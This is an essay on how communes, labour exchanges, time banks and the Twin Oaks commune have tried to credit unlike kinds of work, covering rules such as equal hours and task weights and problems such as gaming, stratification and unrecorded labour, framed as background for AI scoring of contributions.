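# How Communities Have Valued Unlike Kinds of Work, and What It Means for AI Scoring of Contributions

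## The problem of comparing unlike work

Contribution accounting means recording who did what for a community, so that credit, reward or standing can be based on the record. Time banks, communes, collective farms, open-source software projects and Wikipedia have all practised some form of it. They share the difficulty of having to compare different kinds of work when they use the record to give credit.

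A hypothetical village of forty people shares its food and housing and wants to credit each member's work. One day, one member spends an hour nursing a neighbour through a fever, another spends six hours repairing the leaking roof of a family of five, and a third chairs a two-hour meeting at which all forty settle who may draw water in a dry month. The roof repair ranks first by hours worked, and the nursing ranks last. The meeting ranks first by number of people served. The roof repair ranks first again by physical effort, but the meeting is now last. The nursing may rank first by how badly things would have gone without the work, though nobody can know for certain. These measurements can all be accurate and still rank the jobs differently, so the village has to decide which to use, because measuring more won't settle it.

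### What a common scale adds and discards

The village is about to attempt what sociologists call commensuration. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines it as comparing different entities according to a common metric. In the village, it would mean a ledger that records nursing, roofing and chairing in the same unit.

Such a ledger lets the secretary add up a member's work for the year, which is impossible when the work is recorded only as nursing fevers, mending a roof and settling a quarrel about water. A nurse who needs a roof mended can draw on past nursing without having to find a roofer who needs a nurse. A newcomer can see who has been doing most of the work.

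Putting unlike work on one scale hides whatever the scale doesn't measure. An entry of six credits for the roof doesn't show that an apprentice learned to lay tiles that day. Michael Sauder, who studied with Wendy Espeland how a magazine's rankings changed American law schools, described the same loss in an interview, *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021). He said the deans knew their schools' strengths in detail and were frustrated to see outsiders attend to one number. Espeland pointed out that the magazine had chosen, before calculating anything, to apply a single formula to all the schools, although some had a different mission, such as public service. *What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019) makes the general point that measurement rests on classification, and that people have to negotiate how to define what they measure.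 If the village's list of jobs includes repairs but not teaching, the village has decided not to credit teaching before anyone counts the hours.

Espeland and Stevens also treat commensuration as a form of power, and they ask what is at stake when people call something incommensurable. Both points matter in a village of forty, where whoever sets the unit can raise one neighbour's standing and lower another's. A member may also refuse to have a night beside a dying friend recorded as eight credits, because they believe counting it that way would make it a different act.

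### Five rules for setting credit

Communities have used five broad rules, often in mixtures.

Under the equal-hour rule, an hour of any accepted work earns the same credit. The best-known users are modern time banks, in which neighbours trade services by the hour. The rule avoids arguments over whether nursing is worth more than roofing, but someone, usually the recipient or a coordinator, still has to judge whether the work was acceptable and whether the full hour was worked.

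A task weight is a number that makes one kind of work earn more or less credit than another. An assembly, a manager or a planner has to judge which work deserves a higher weight, and the possible criteria (skill, danger, dirt, a shortage of volunteers) often conflict. For example, cleaning latrines would get a low weight based on skill but a high one based on how few people want to do it.

A person rating is a number assigned to a worker that sets how much credit their time earns, whatever the task. A supervisor or the assembled neighbours must judge how strong, how skilled and perhaps how willing each worker is. An unfair rating hurts a worker on every job, while an unfair weight on a task such as roofing hurts people only while they are doing that task.

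Peer recognition consists of awards or thanks that fellow members give, with no fixed exchange rate between kinds of work. Any member who notices the work and responds acts as its judge, so the outcome depends partly on who noticed.

A derived score is a score that software computes from activity records using a formula or model. Its designers choose which records to use and how much each should add, usually before the work is done. An AI scorer, an AI model that assigns credit, rank or reward to human contributions, takes over some of that judgment case by case, but people still choose its evidence and instructions.

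All five rules concern how much a piece of work earns. Every scheme also has to decide what counts as work and what the credit buys, and a community can get one of these decisions right and another badly wrong. Suppose the village adopts equal hours but rules that meetings are a civic duty and earn nothing. The chair then gets no credit, even under the most egalitarian rule. Now suppose the meeting does earn two credits. A mistake of one credit hardly matters if credits buy only a mention at the harvest supper, but people will contest every entry if credits determine a family's share of the grain. If credit becomes a convertible reward, one that its holder can exchange for money or for something sold for money, people with no interest in the village also have a reason to collect it.

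Three problems recur under all the rules. One is gaming, which means raising one's credit without a matching increase in the value of one's contributions. A villager who earns credit per repair might patch the same leak poorly four times when one sound patch would have held. Gaming need not involve lying, since the villager in this example did make every repair listed in the ledger.

Stratification happens when lasting ranks in credit, influence or esteem form within a community. Suppose the village lets members with the most credit pick their jobs first. They pick the jobs that earn the most credit, so they pick first again the next month. After some years, the same few families sit on the committee that sets the weights, even though nobody has cheated.

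Unrecorded work is useful work that the accounting system doesn't capture. For example, a villager walking home from a meeting might talk two others out of a feud over the well, but the village secretary wouldn't record it as work. Better record-keeping can capture some of this work, though it takes up everyone's time. Much of the work of keeping the peace, however, succeeds only because no one is writing it down.

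### Warren's Time Store

Adam Smith used the example of a nation of hunters to show how labour could serve as the common scale. If killing a beaver takes twice the labour of killing a deer, one beaver should exchange for two deer. Smith confined this rule to an early state of society, before anyone owned land or had accumulated capital, but some reformers of the 1820s dropped that restriction.

Josiah Warren, an American anarchist, opened a shop in Cincinnati on 18 May 1827 that people called the Time Store. He had lived in New Harmony, the Indiana community founded by the Welsh manufacturer Robert Owen. The financial panic of 1819 had left the region around Cincinnati short of money and, according to *Labour for labour exchange in practice*, a history of co-operative experiments in Britain and the United States, deeply distrustful of banknotes. Warren sold goods at cost plus a markup of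 7 per cent, later 4, for the labour of bringing them to market. He also charged for the time he spent serving each customer, which he measured with a dial. Customers could pay with labour notes, which were written promises to perform a stated amount of work. Twelve pounds of corn stood for one hour, which gave the notes a reference point that didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Customers did not linger, because they paid for the shopkeeper's minutes on the dial. Warren reported doing more business in an hour than an ordinary shop did in a day, and closed for part of the day to rest. Goods were much cheaper than at competing stores, and another shop in the neighbourhood adopted the method. A board on the wall listed services people wanted or offered, so they could also trade work directly with one another.

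Fleischmann's *A History of Timebanking* quotes an early biographer of Warren who described the principle as labour exchanged "hour for hour with other kinds of labor". In practice, Warren allowed hard or disagreeable work to earn more per hour. The store's maxim was "cost the limit of price", where cost meant the exertion the work demanded of the worker, so an hour of such work cost more than an hour of easy work. Skilled work earned extra credit only to the extent that it was harder. Warren never found a way to establish how many minutes of one job took as much exertion as an hour of another, and left it to individual judgment, which amounts to a task weight that nobody was appointed to set.

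Warren closed the store in May 1830 to found colonies on the same principle, satisfied that the experiment had worked. (Fleischmann says instead that Warren left it to a friend after two years.) But the store's success is weaker evidence about pricing unlike work than it seems. Most of what a customer paid was the ordinary cost of the goods, and the part reckoned in time was mainly for one man's shopkeeping, not for jobs as different as a nurse's and a roofer's.

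### Owen's labour exchange

Owen attempted something much larger with the National Equitable Labour Exchange, which opened in 1832 in Gray's Inn Road, London. Artisans could deposit goods they had made, receive labour notes for them, and spend the notes on goods others had deposited. It is unclear who had the idea first. According to one tradition, Warren suggested it to Owen at New Harmony in 1826, but Warren credited Owen. The Victorian co-operator George Jacob Holyoake wrote a long account of the exchanges, which the website Minor Victorian Writers reprints as *History of Co-operation (3)*.

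A shoemaker brought a pair of shoes to a labour exchange with an invoice of their cost, which valued labour at sixpence an hour. Materials were converted to hours at the same rate, so leather worth three shillings would have counted as six hours. If the sewing took eight hours, the shoes were priced at fourteen hours and the shoemaker received a note for that amount, less a commission. The exchanges that Owen supervised charged a halfpenny in the shilling, about 4 per cent.

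Owen foresaw that if makers earned credit for the hours they actually spent, the slowest shoemaker would earn the most for the same shoes. The price was therefore to be based on the time needed by a worker with "an average degree of skill and industry". In practice, according to *Labour for labour exchange in practice*, committees or trained inspectors estimated that time. This stopped makers from earning more by working slowly, but it also meant that notes denominated in hours depended on someone's opinion of how long a teapot should take to make. In *The National Equitable Labour Exchange*, the Co-operative Heritage Trust records disagreements about these estimates, along with complaints that sixpence was too little.

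A fast shoemaker could gain by making in six hours what the inspectors valued at eight. But the rate was no higher for skilled trades than for unskilled ones, or for unpleasant work than for pleasant work. Owen expected education to remove the problem, since people brought up properly would be able and willing to do any kind of work. Holyoake was not persuaded, because a second-rate shoemaker's hour might not be worth sixpence, while a skilful oculist's labour might be worth a hundred guineas.

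For a while the exchanges were very popular. When the Birmingham branch opened in July 1833, members deposited 18,000 hours' worth of goods on the first day and withdrew 900 hours' worth. Withdrawals there never exceeded half of deposits. For a branch in Blackfriars Road, London, Holyoake reports deposits of £32,000 and withdrawals of £16,000. Some lag was natural because people could save their notes, but much of the stock remained because nobody wanted it. The Co-operative Heritage Trust explains that most of Owen's followers were artisans, so craft goods piled up and food was scarce.

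Outside traders profited from the gap between the exchanges' prices and shop prices. Suppose an exchange prices a fire-screen and a good hat at ten hours each, or five shillings, while in the shops the screen fetches two shillings and the hat seven. A shopkeeper who deposits the screen and takes the hat has turned two shillings' worth of goods into seven without breaking a rule. Holyoake describes shopkeepers doing this in the morning before the public arrived, with signs in their windows saying they accepted labour notes. Each such trade left the exchange with one more screen and one fewer hat, so the next holder of a ten-hour note had fewer good things to choose from. As the notes lost value, dealers bought them cheaply and used them to take more of the good stock. At one exchange, the managers also let friends deposit useless things at special valuations, a form of favouritism that didn't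 depend on any flaw in the pricing.

William Robert Wood, whom Owen chose to manage the Birmingham exchange, wanted valuers who knew what an article would fetch if the exchange had to sell it to a stranger. Such valuers would probably have stopped the shopkeepers, but they would also have made the notes reflect the market's ranking of oculists and chair painters again, which the exchange existed to replace.

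Holyoake nevertheless blames the collapse chiefly on a landlord. The owner of the Gray's Inn Road building saw how much trade the exchange was doing, demanded £1,400 a year in rent, and then sent in sixty-four men who broke down the doors and put the directors in the street. Holyoake dates this to January 1834, but the placard he quotes from the landlord's rival company gives January 1833. The earlier date fits better, because *Work Hours on a Voucher*, from the International Institute of Social History, describes a forty-hour note issued in July 1833, when the exchange had already moved to Charlotte Street. To support his view, Holyoake notes that on the last day in the old building members deposited 6,915 hours' worth of goods and took out 5,850, a far healthier ratio than Birmingham's. These figures are weak evidence, because members who expected the doors to close had good reason to spend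 their notes that day.

The eviction damaged the exchange, but it cannot explain why all the branches closed in 1834, including those that had never had a dispute with a London landlord. The exchange had traded for months at its second address, and Owen had turned his attention to trade unions by the end of 1833. He made up a deficit of £2,500. The branches all used the sixpenny hour, and the unsold stock it left is the likelier cause of their closure.

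## Time banks: an hour for an hour

Modern time banks trade only services, so they avoid the unsold goods that piled up in Owen's exchanges. An hour of driving, gardening or tax help earns one credit, and no inspector estimates how long the job should have taken. The rule is stricter than Warren's, because hard or unpleasant work earns nothing extra. The scheme therefore needs people with valuable skills to accept the same rate as everyone else.

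### How a credit moves

A new member lists the services they can offer and those they want, usually on a website that works like classified advertisements. *Time's up* (Wilson-Thomas, 2021) gives an example in which Freda gardens for Gayle for an hour and then has an hour of computer tuition from Gary. Gayle may have found Freda in the listings, or a coordinator may have suggested the match. Once they log the hour, the software moves one credit from Gayle's account to Freda's, and after the tuition it moves one from Freda's to Gary's.

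Cahn and Gray (2015) set out the usual rules in *The Time Bank Solution*. Members can't sell credits or turn them into money, and someone who has received an hour may feel obliged to give one back but has no legal duty to. Members also earn credits for group projects, such as helping at a farmers' market. No single person receives this help, so the time bank goes into debt, and the members understand that it will never repay the debt.

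Some programmes have loosened the ban on conversion, making their credits convertible rewards in a limited sense. Goodwin and Cahn (2018), in *Unmet Needs and Unused Capacities*, mention credits that bought recycled computers, food from a food bank or a contribution towards rent.

The coordinator, or time broker, recruits members, arranges matches, keeps the records and telephones members who have become inactive. Not every American time bank pays its coordinator, although Wilson-Thomas describes the post as paid in all time banks. In *Beyond Longevity*, Xu, Sellers and colleagues (2024) mapped more than 480 American time banks and interviewed founders and coordinators of 23. Only about a quarter of the 23 had a paid lead coordinator.

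### Why Cahn made every hour equal

Edgar Cahn, an American law professor, developed time banking in the 1980s. Goodwin and Cahn argue that wages are prices, and that scarcity raises prices. But the skills humans needed most, such as looking after children, had to be common for the species to survive the Stone Age. Markets therefore pay little or nothing for some of the work people need most. Cahn, who wrote with Gray that they "refused to give money a monopoly on the definition of value," wanted a second currency for that work, to exist alongside the dollar.

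He also objected to one-way charity, in which the volunteer gains moral standing and may burn out, while the person helped loses dignity and learns that having problems gets attention. A credit lets that person give something back. In Chicago, more than a thousand pupils at 20 public schools earned credits by tutoring younger children, and many of the best tutors had previously been labeled with conditions such as attention deficit disorder.

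The argument about dignity supports equal hours, but the argument about wages doesn't by itself. If the market underpays childcare, a time bank could correct this by giving childcare a higher task weight than yoga. Cahn and Gray say that treating all hours alike empowers people whom the market does not value. If a retired cleaner's hour earned half as much as a lawyer's, the time bank would be telling the cleaner that it valued them less. The equal-hour rule is based on a view about the members rather than a measurement of their work.

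### What a massage teacher gains

Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, led a team that studied a time bank from the inside. In an interview with Kevin Stark for the website Shareable, she said that the time bank's common services, such as driving or walking a dog, were worth about $10–15 an hour outside it, while a yoga or massage teacher was more likely to charge $75 or $80.

Suppose a dog walker who could earn $15 an hour walks a massage teacher's dog for an hour and spends the credit on a massage that normally costs $75. Earning the cash for that massage would have taken five hours of dog walking. The massage teacher has given up an hour that a client would have bought for $75 and received a walk worth $15. These two prices are the closest together in Schor's ranges, and the furthest apart have a ratio of eight to one.

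The massage teacher can do better by joining the time bank without offering massage. An hour spent driving a neighbour to the doctor earns the same credit, which will buy a yoga class if a yoga teacher still offers one. But the yoga teacher can reason the same way. If everyone with a well-paid trade offers driving instead, a credit will buy driving and little else, and the dog walker who hoped for a massage has less reason to earn one. Shopkeepers took the good hats from Owen's exchange, whereas a time bank's most valuable services may never be offered.

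This arithmetic overstates the sacrifice of a massage teacher with an empty afternoon, who gives up some rest but no paying client. However, part of the $75 covers rent, oils and the time between clients, which the credit doesn't pay for.

Schor found that members joined because they liked the principle of equal time, but in practice they disliked the idea that their own service was worth only as much as anyone else's. Many also didn't need bartered services, so they treated membership as volunteering and never spent what they earned. A massage teacher could take part this way without feeling cheated, since someone who means the hour as a gift needn't care what the credit buys. Writing about a Massachusetts time bank called the Time Trade Circle, the blogger jefftk (2011) compared a lawyer offering legal advice with someone willing to run errands in *The Value of an Hour*, and judged that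 equal hours didn't work well in practice.

Shih, Bellotti and colleagues (2015) studied the problem on a larger scale in *Unequal time for unequal value*. They analysed records from the three largest time banks in the hOurworld network, which had over 3,500 members and 33,000 completed exchanges, or about nine per member, and surveyed 446 members of more than 120 time banks. They concluded that valuing every hour equally causes tension between members who want something practical from the scheme and those who join out of idealism or altruism, and recommended that future systems offer different rewards to suit different motives.

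Collom (2007), in *The Motivations, Engagement, Satisfaction, Outcomes, and Demographics of Time Bank Participants*, surveyed one American time bank and got answers from 233 of its 505 members. About 83 per cent of respondents scored high on a scale of practical need, and about the same share scored high on a scale of values such as creating a better society. Most respondents, at least 65 per cent, must therefore have scored high on both.

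Collom's results also suggest that missing services were a smaller problem than Schor's account implies. Members said that being too busy or not hearing from other members limited them more than a lack of the services they wanted. Fewer than one in ten preferred only to give. The difference may be because this time bank's members had low incomes and so had more need of help they couldn't afford. But Collom surveyed only current members, so the survey would have missed a massage teacher who had left over the exchange rate.

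### Who gets asked

The equal-hour rule fixes what an hour earns but not how many hours a member gets to work. If two members offer proofreading and one gets ten requests a month while the other gets none, their balances will soon differ as much as if they earned different wages.

Schor saw members choose partners in ways that reflected class, rejecting people whose messages had poor grammar or whose websites looked bad. Members knew they had joined a market of amateurs, she said, but still wanted something more professional. The people most likely to be rejected for these reasons overlap with the people Cahn wanted to bring in. A carpenter who spells badly earns the same credit per hour as anyone else, but can still end up without work.

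In Collom's survey, 75 per cent of respondents wanted to receive more services and 56 per cent wanted to provide more, but 59 per cent said that other members' failure to call them limited their participation to some or to a great extent. Prejudice may not explain the missing calls, because busy people put off asking and 47 per cent found others hard to reach. But it could have affected whom members chose to call. Most of them often or always searched the listings that the office sent by email, and few relied on people they had met at social events, which 73 per cent never or hardly ever attended. A member who knew nobody would therefore have been judged on the written listing alone.

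Xu and colleagues report that some time banks considered letting members rate the services they received, and treat this as a habit carried over from the money economy. Ratings might have reassured members who were about to let a stranger fix their wiring. Every hour would still have earned one credit, but members who already had good scores would probably have received more requests. Schor suspected that this happened on TaskRabbit, a commercial site for odd jobs, where people with great ratings and many completed tasks were hired often and others struggled to find work.

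### Care work in a British time bank

Wilson-Thomas took part in a time bank of about 150 members in a medium-sized British city for a year from September 2013, teaching weekly English classes for credits. Wilson-Thomas also interviewed all five staff, 24 members and one volunteer outside the scheme, and wanted to know whether the scheme gave more value to care and housework. Most members and staff were women, as in most time banks.

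One single mother, a recent migrant, had tried to run a group at the centre. She and another single mother wanted to arrange for someone to mind their children during classes, which would also have helped other parents attend. The centre required a risk assessment, and the building turned out to be unsuitable for children. Because the centre never accepted the childcare as work, it earned no credit and the equal-hour rule didn't help the mothers. Without childcare, they also had less chance to earn credits for anything else.

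Another woman, a Yemeni mother of six who lived on benefits, had come to the centre for English lessons. These had been free before the time bank, but learners now had to earn credits or pay a charge, which she couldn't afford. Each week she did ironing for the kitchen staff and gave the credit to her English tutor, who spent it in the café. Four staff members independently chose her as an example of what the time bank could do for people. Her tutor said the woman disliked ironing but did it with a smile because it was something she could give.

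Cahn would see a woman who was no longer only a recipient. Wilson-Thomas sees a woman who already did a great deal of unpaid housework and had to do more of it, in a building where the staff earned wages. She was plainly worse off than if the lessons had been free. But the centre had lost most of its income from public contracts and adopted the time bank partly to keep going with fewer staff, so without it there may have been no lessons.

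Two other women spent three hours a day, at least four days a week, organising English lessons, and one of them hoped the experience would help her get a job. The funders required the centre to move members towards paid work, but Wilson-Thomas saw nobody find a reliable job during the year. One centre can't represent hundreds of time banks, but at this one the organisers' decisions about what to accept and what to charge for mattered more to these women than the rate per hour.

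### Credits nobody spends

Members who give and never take can bring a time bank to a halt. Every credit in Freda's account is a debit in someone else's, except for credits that the time bank issues itself. If Freda gives ten hours and asks for nothing, the other members' combined balance falls by ten hours. They can't earn those hours back from her, and if they are also unwilling to go below zero, they will stop asking for help.

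The coordinator of the Onion River Exchange in Vermont told Xu and colleagues that he had held back requests for fear of a negative balance. He later came to see a negative balance as a hug from the community, a sign that he had received more help than he had given. Other members never came to see it that way. At a Catholic Charities time bank in Louisiana, participants felt it was selfish to give and expect something in return, so they didn't spend their credits, and the time bank closed. A time bank founded by two faith communities in Toledo, Ohio, had plenty of offers of help but hardly anyone willing to accept them. One in Indiana had the reverse problem, and its founder concluded that people wanted to receive help but not to give it.

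Mature time banks get around this by keeping community accounts, or by having members who don't mind leaving a surplus unused. Members can also give their credits away. These arrangements let people keep helping each other, but they weaken the link between earning and spending. If a member never intends to spend a credit, it works much like a thank-you note, and it hardly matters how much of another service, such as yoga, it could buy.

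### Missing and inflated hours

A dishonest member could log two hours for a one-hour visit, and an honest but slow gardener could earn more than a quick one. But most of the evidence on logging concerns hours that members failed to record. In Collom's survey, 44 per cent had at least once given help without reporting it, and 7 per cent had done so many times. Cahn and Gray estimate that at least half of all time bank members do not record their hours regularly. At the ArchCare TimeBank in New York, members recorded about 58,000 hours between August 2014 and the end of 2017, but Goodwin and Cahn report that only 10 per cent said they logged their hours consistently. Ranking those members by credit would partly rank them by how conscientiously they logged their hours.

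Collom asked about hours that members left out, so the answers don't show whether members also reported hours they hadn't worked. Such padding is probably uncommon, because credits can't be exchanged for cash, many members have more than they will spend, and any extra hour is deducted from the account of a neighbour who was there and knows when the visit ended.

That last safeguard is missing when members work for the time bank itself. Xu and colleagues found that as much as 90 per cent of exchanges in young time banks supported the organisation, so no individual was spending credits on those hours or had a personal reason to question them. Collom's survey gives a harmless example of the looseness this allows. The time bank gave each respondent one Time Dollar, its name for a credit, for a questionnaire that took 26 minutes on average.

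### A food swap with no common unit

Schor and Connor Fitzmaurice also studied people who tried to trade without any unit. For *Homemade Matters*, they followed a monthly food swap in a large city in the north-eastern United States for two years. Fitzmaurice observed for about 80 hours as a participant and interviewed six people. Members brought food they had made, sampled one another's and wrote bids on a sheet beside each item. The usual rate was one item for one item, such as a jar of jelly for a jar of pickles.

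Both sides had to want the trade, and the members never agreed on what made homemade food worth having. Truffles made from crushed Oreo biscuits failed because the biscuits came from a factory. A live culture for brewing kombucha, a fermented tea, struck people as too odd, and vegan stuffing in plastic bags looked like leftovers. Everyone remembered a lime marmalade as the ideal item, which was simple enough to eat every morning but so much trouble to make that few people would do it.

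Newcomers left with full bowls and mostly didn't return. Attendance fell from 25 or 30 people to about ten within a year, and only Fitzmaurice and one angry member who hadn't seen the announcement on Twitter turned up to one cancelled swap. Nearly all the members were white, college-educated women in their late twenties or thirties, so large social differences can't explain the failure to agree. Fitzmaurice and Schor blame the way the group defined itself by what it opposed. Members rejected both industrial food and the expensive artisanal alternative, which left very little they would accept.

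A credit would have helped with part of this. The woman with the stuffing needed one person who both liked stuffing and had something she wanted. With credits, she could have sold the stuffing to one person and spent the credit on another's marmalade, just as Freda could garden for Gayle and collect her hour from Gary. But no unit would have made people want the stuffing, just as having a unit didn't make time bank members accept a badly written listing. Poor organisation also hurt the swap, so its collapse is only modest evidence that a common scale is valuable.

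### What the defenders say

Defenders of time banks reply that credits are meant to ignore market prices, so the massage teacher's complaint holds the scheme to a standard it was not designed to meet. Diprose (2020), in *Transacting services through time banking*, argues that time banks give people a more equal way to exchange labour and reduce their reliance on wages, but does not claim that they cure every injustice of waged work.

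There is some evidence that inclusion happens. At a potluck held by the Media Time Bank in Pennsylvania, an elderly member said she had been reluctant to ask for help because she had no outstanding skills to offer in return, and was surprised to hear that younger members prized her sewing and cooking. Cahn and Gray cite a 2009 survey of older members of a New York time bank, in which 90 per cent said they had made new friends through it. Both examples come from people who had joined and stayed, so they are little evidence of what happened to those who listed a service and never got a call. The reply also depends on members trading, because a cleaner whose hours nobody requests gets much the same message about the value of the work as in the labour market, even if the time bank ignores prices.

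Xu and colleagues defend time banks' short lives as well as their inaccurate valuation of work. Most time banks are small and close early. Of the 23 in the study, seven were inactive when the researchers contacted them, and five of those had either never opened or closed within a year of opening. Exhausted coordinators were a common cause. The coordinator in Orange County, California, had a full-time job and gave up whole weekends before stepping back. After the founder of the Media time bank left, the search for new leaders took so long that the offers on its website expired and people forgot about it.

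But former members may go on helping one another without logging their hours. Former members in Media started a mutual aid group, and a friend of the founder of the Cowry Collective in St. Louis put up a sign-up sheet for exchanges in her apartment building. Xu and colleagues argue that people apply a double standard when they treat the rapid failure of businesses as a sign of a healthy market but the closure of a time bank as proof that time banking doesn't work.

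That is fair to time banks that closed after people had got to know each other, but it is harder to apply to one that closed because nobody would accept help. The researchers interviewed founders and coordinators, who have reason to remember their work kindly. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller study would need ordinary members.

### Time banks in 2026

At the time of Collom's survey, the United States had 59 time banks and Britain had 77. Cahn and Gray counted about 500 in the United States in 2015, with some 37,000 members, an average of 74 per time bank. Britain had 278 time banks in 2020.

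Time banks now compete with apps that can find a driver or a handyman for cash within minutes. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported that the Time Trade Circle still mattered a great deal to elderly and disabled people and to mothers of children with special needs. One member relied on it for rides to medical appointments in Boston. The cash price is often the obstacle for these people, so an app doesn't replace the time bank for them.

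Truthout's *Digital Tools Are Fueling the Rise of New "Time Exchange" Solidarity Economies* (February 2026) described a time bank in Kent, Ohio, where older white women and immigrant families had got to know each other through exchanges. Dawn Albright, who chairs its board, said that about 70 per cent of the members were older women and that the time bank was usually short of healthy young men. An employer with the same shortage could offer higher pay for heavy lifting, but the time bank can offer only one credit an hour, the same as for a friendly phone call.

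## Twin Oaks: from weighted tasks to equal hours

Twin Oaks, a commune in rural Virginia, began by giving extra credit for jobs few people wanted, which a time bank can't do. Its members spent years trying to make these task weights fair, then gave up and credited almost every hour equally.

Kat Kinkade and seven others started Twin Oaks in 1967. Members own the land and businesses in common, and each owes a weekly quota of labor credits. Members who fall behind are in what they call the "labor hole", and those who work extra earn holiday. A credit matters much less than a wage would, because each member receives housing, food, healthcare and some spending money.

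### Skinner's labour credits

The founders took the idea of weighting tasks from *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community whose residents work four hours a day. GEO's *Working on the Good Life at Twin Oaks Community*, which a member wrote in 2001, reports that an hour of cleaning sewers in the novel earned 1.5 credits and an hour in the flower garden earned 0.1. Skinner credited the principle to Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), in which miners work very short hours and people in light trades work the longest.

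The hours a member must work equal the quota divided by the task's weight, which is the number of credits it earns per hour. If the quota is 40 credits a week, someone who only cleans sewers, at 1.5 credits an hour, finishes in 26 hours and 40 minutes. Someone who only tends flowers, at 0.1 credits an hour, would need 400 hours. A week has only 168 hours, so no one could meet the quota by tending flowers alone.

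Skinner's community adjusted its weights according to demand. In principle, the right weights would make every job equally attractive, because extra free time would make up for unpleasant work such as cleaning sewers, but Twin Oaks had to work out what those weights were.

### One weight for each job

Kinkade had already seen one method fail at Walden House, a shared house in Washington where she lived before Twin Oaks. *Gifting and Sharing* (Butcher, 2007) quotes the newsletter where she described it. Housemates sat in a circle and bid for each chore by naming how many credits they would do it for, and the lowest bidder took the job. Only the inventor understood the system, nobody could tell whether they were getting a good deal, and the bidding took up Sunday evenings. The house set a ceiling on bids, which soon became something like fixed credit values.

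At Twin Oaks, members began by crediting only work they didn't enjoy, which at first meant housework. Then they tired of hoeing the garden and added that. Within a month, they were crediting all useful work.

According to the GEO article, members first tried to decide as a group which jobs deserved more credit, and ended up competing over whose job was the hardest and least desirable. The people who did a job knew the most about it, but they also gained if others believed it was awful. A member who honestly described a job as tolerable would have lost credit to one who complained.

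By December 1968, the weights depended on sign-ups instead. If too many people volunteered for a job, its credit fell by 10 per cent. If too few did, the loser of a coin toss had to do it, and its credit rose by 10 per cent. A job that had too few volunteers four times in a row would rise from 1.0 to 1.46 credits an hour. This system relied on what members did rather than what they said, although someone who liked a job could still wait to sign up until its credit rose, at the risk that another member would take it.

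In Altz's *Interview with Gerri Frantz* (1996), Frantz, who joined in 1970, said that popular work earned about 0.8 credits an hour. She thought the paid jobs in Richmond, which members took in turns to bring in cash, might have earned 1.2. Members working there were away for 12 to 14 hours a day and earned credit for all of it, so they built up large holiday balances. But many left the commune during their turn, taking their last week's pay with them, so the extra credit evidently didn't make up for the work.

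The weights also caused inflation. They were meant to average one credit an hour, but whole areas of work kept entering and leaving the system, which upset the balance. When members checked the totals around the end of 1969, they found that the quota of 52 credits represented only 41.6 hours of work, or 1.25 credits an hour. Credits that members had saved for holidays now covered less time off. The commune scaled the credits down, and the rate for construction fell to 0.7 an hour. The quota fell too, but Kinkade found the change hard to explain to people who saw only that three hours of building now earned them about two credits.

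### A different weight for each member

In October 1970, members began ranking about forty kinds of work by preference. Much of the work was being done slowly or badly, and the lists were meant to encourage people to specialise. They also gave the commune a new way to set credits. A member's first choice earned 0.9 credits an hour, the next few earned 1.0, and disliked jobs far down the list could earn 1.5. With a quota of 40 credits, someone who did only their favourite work would owe about 44 hours, while someone who did only jobs at the 1.5 rate would owe about 27.

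Josiah Warren had based prices on the exertion that work demanded, and left people to judge it for themselves. The preference lists took that idea further by setting a separate weight for each worker in each job.

Two people could now spend three hours canning tomatoes together and earn 2.7 and 4.5 credits, because the first enjoyed the work and the second didn't. A member who came to enjoy canning would have earned fewer credits for it. Kinkade later wrote that the unequal credit felt bad, however logically the members had arrived at it. Ingrid Komar, who published a study of the commune in 1983, compared it to paying teachers less than refuse collectors because teachers are devoted to their work.

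The weighted system was also easy to game. Suppose a member who loves mending fences ranks it near the bottom of the list, knowing that the job always needs people. The work then earns 1.5 credits an hour instead of 0.9, which saves the member about 18 hours of work a week. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who visited in 1971, heard from a member that people were doing this. Nobody could prove that a ranking was false, and the only remedy was to criticise the people responsible at weekly feedback meetings, which they were the least likely to attend.

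### Kinkade's argument from taste

Kinkade wrote that the commune declared the weights a failure in 1974, after at least four versions. Rob Loring, who assigned work at the time, remembered the weights fading away between 1975 and 1977. As fewer members stated any preference other than 1.0, he could usually find someone willing to do a job at the ordinary rate. Both accounts may be right, since members could have rejected the principle before the paperwork disappeared.

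In her book *Is It Utopia Yet?* (1994), Kinkade argued that Skinner had been wrong to think people agree on which jobs are unpleasant. Every job appeals to some people but not to all, so in a group of forty or more it is pointless to call one job more desirable than another. Some members would rather rake sludge at the sewage plant than sit through a three-hour meeting. If they volunteer for the sludge, the commune has no reason to give extra credit for it. She added that changing the credit doesn't help when nobody wants a job.

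But a job that one person enjoys may need ten people. Everyone at Twin Oaks has to take a turn washing dishes. In 1979, East Wind, a sister commune in Missouri that Kinkade co-founded, introduced a separate quota for hard-to-assign work such as cleaning. Both communes share out unpopular work this way without having to assign it a higher value, which suggests they couldn't rely on people's preferences alone to get it done.

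The shortage can be more serious when the work brings in money. After Frantz left in 1973 to help found East Wind, Twin Oaks stopped sending people to outside jobs and encouraged members to do what they enjoyed. Hardly anyone enjoyed earning income, and by her account the commune soon faced its worst financial crisis. Virginia Public Radio's *Twin Oaks Community looks to what's next* (2025) reported that the commune was making less tofu than it could sell because too few members had volunteered for the work since the height of the pandemic.

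Making tofu is also hard on the body. Clutterbuck's *Understanding Utopia* reprints a comment from a former member, who said that a 42-hour week was fine for people with varied work but harder for those doing manual labour, some of whom overdid it and ruined their bodies. Kinkade's argument doesn't cover this, because a person who enjoys heavy work can still be worn out by it. Her experience is better evidence that members couldn't agree on weights than that every job deserved the same weight.

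### What counts as work

Equal hours ended the arguments over rates, but members still had to decide which work earned credit, and work that didn't in effect had a weight of zero. According to the GEO article, nothing offends members faster than a suggestion that some of their work shouldn't earn credit.

The quota was 45.5 hours a week in 2001, and about two-thirds of the work was domestic. Based on that proportion, crediting only the work that made money would have cut the quota to roughly 15 hours (the article's figure is twenty), but people would still have had to cook and clean in their own time.

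Some members wanted exercise, juggling classes or the Sunday knitting group to count toward the work quota. If everyone could claim three hours of exercise a week, the commune would have to raise the quota by three hours to get the same cooking and milking done. Members who already exercised would notice no difference, but someone who preferred reading would have to work three more hours or take up exercise. Members who liked to spend their free time reading, meditating or chatting objected for this reason.

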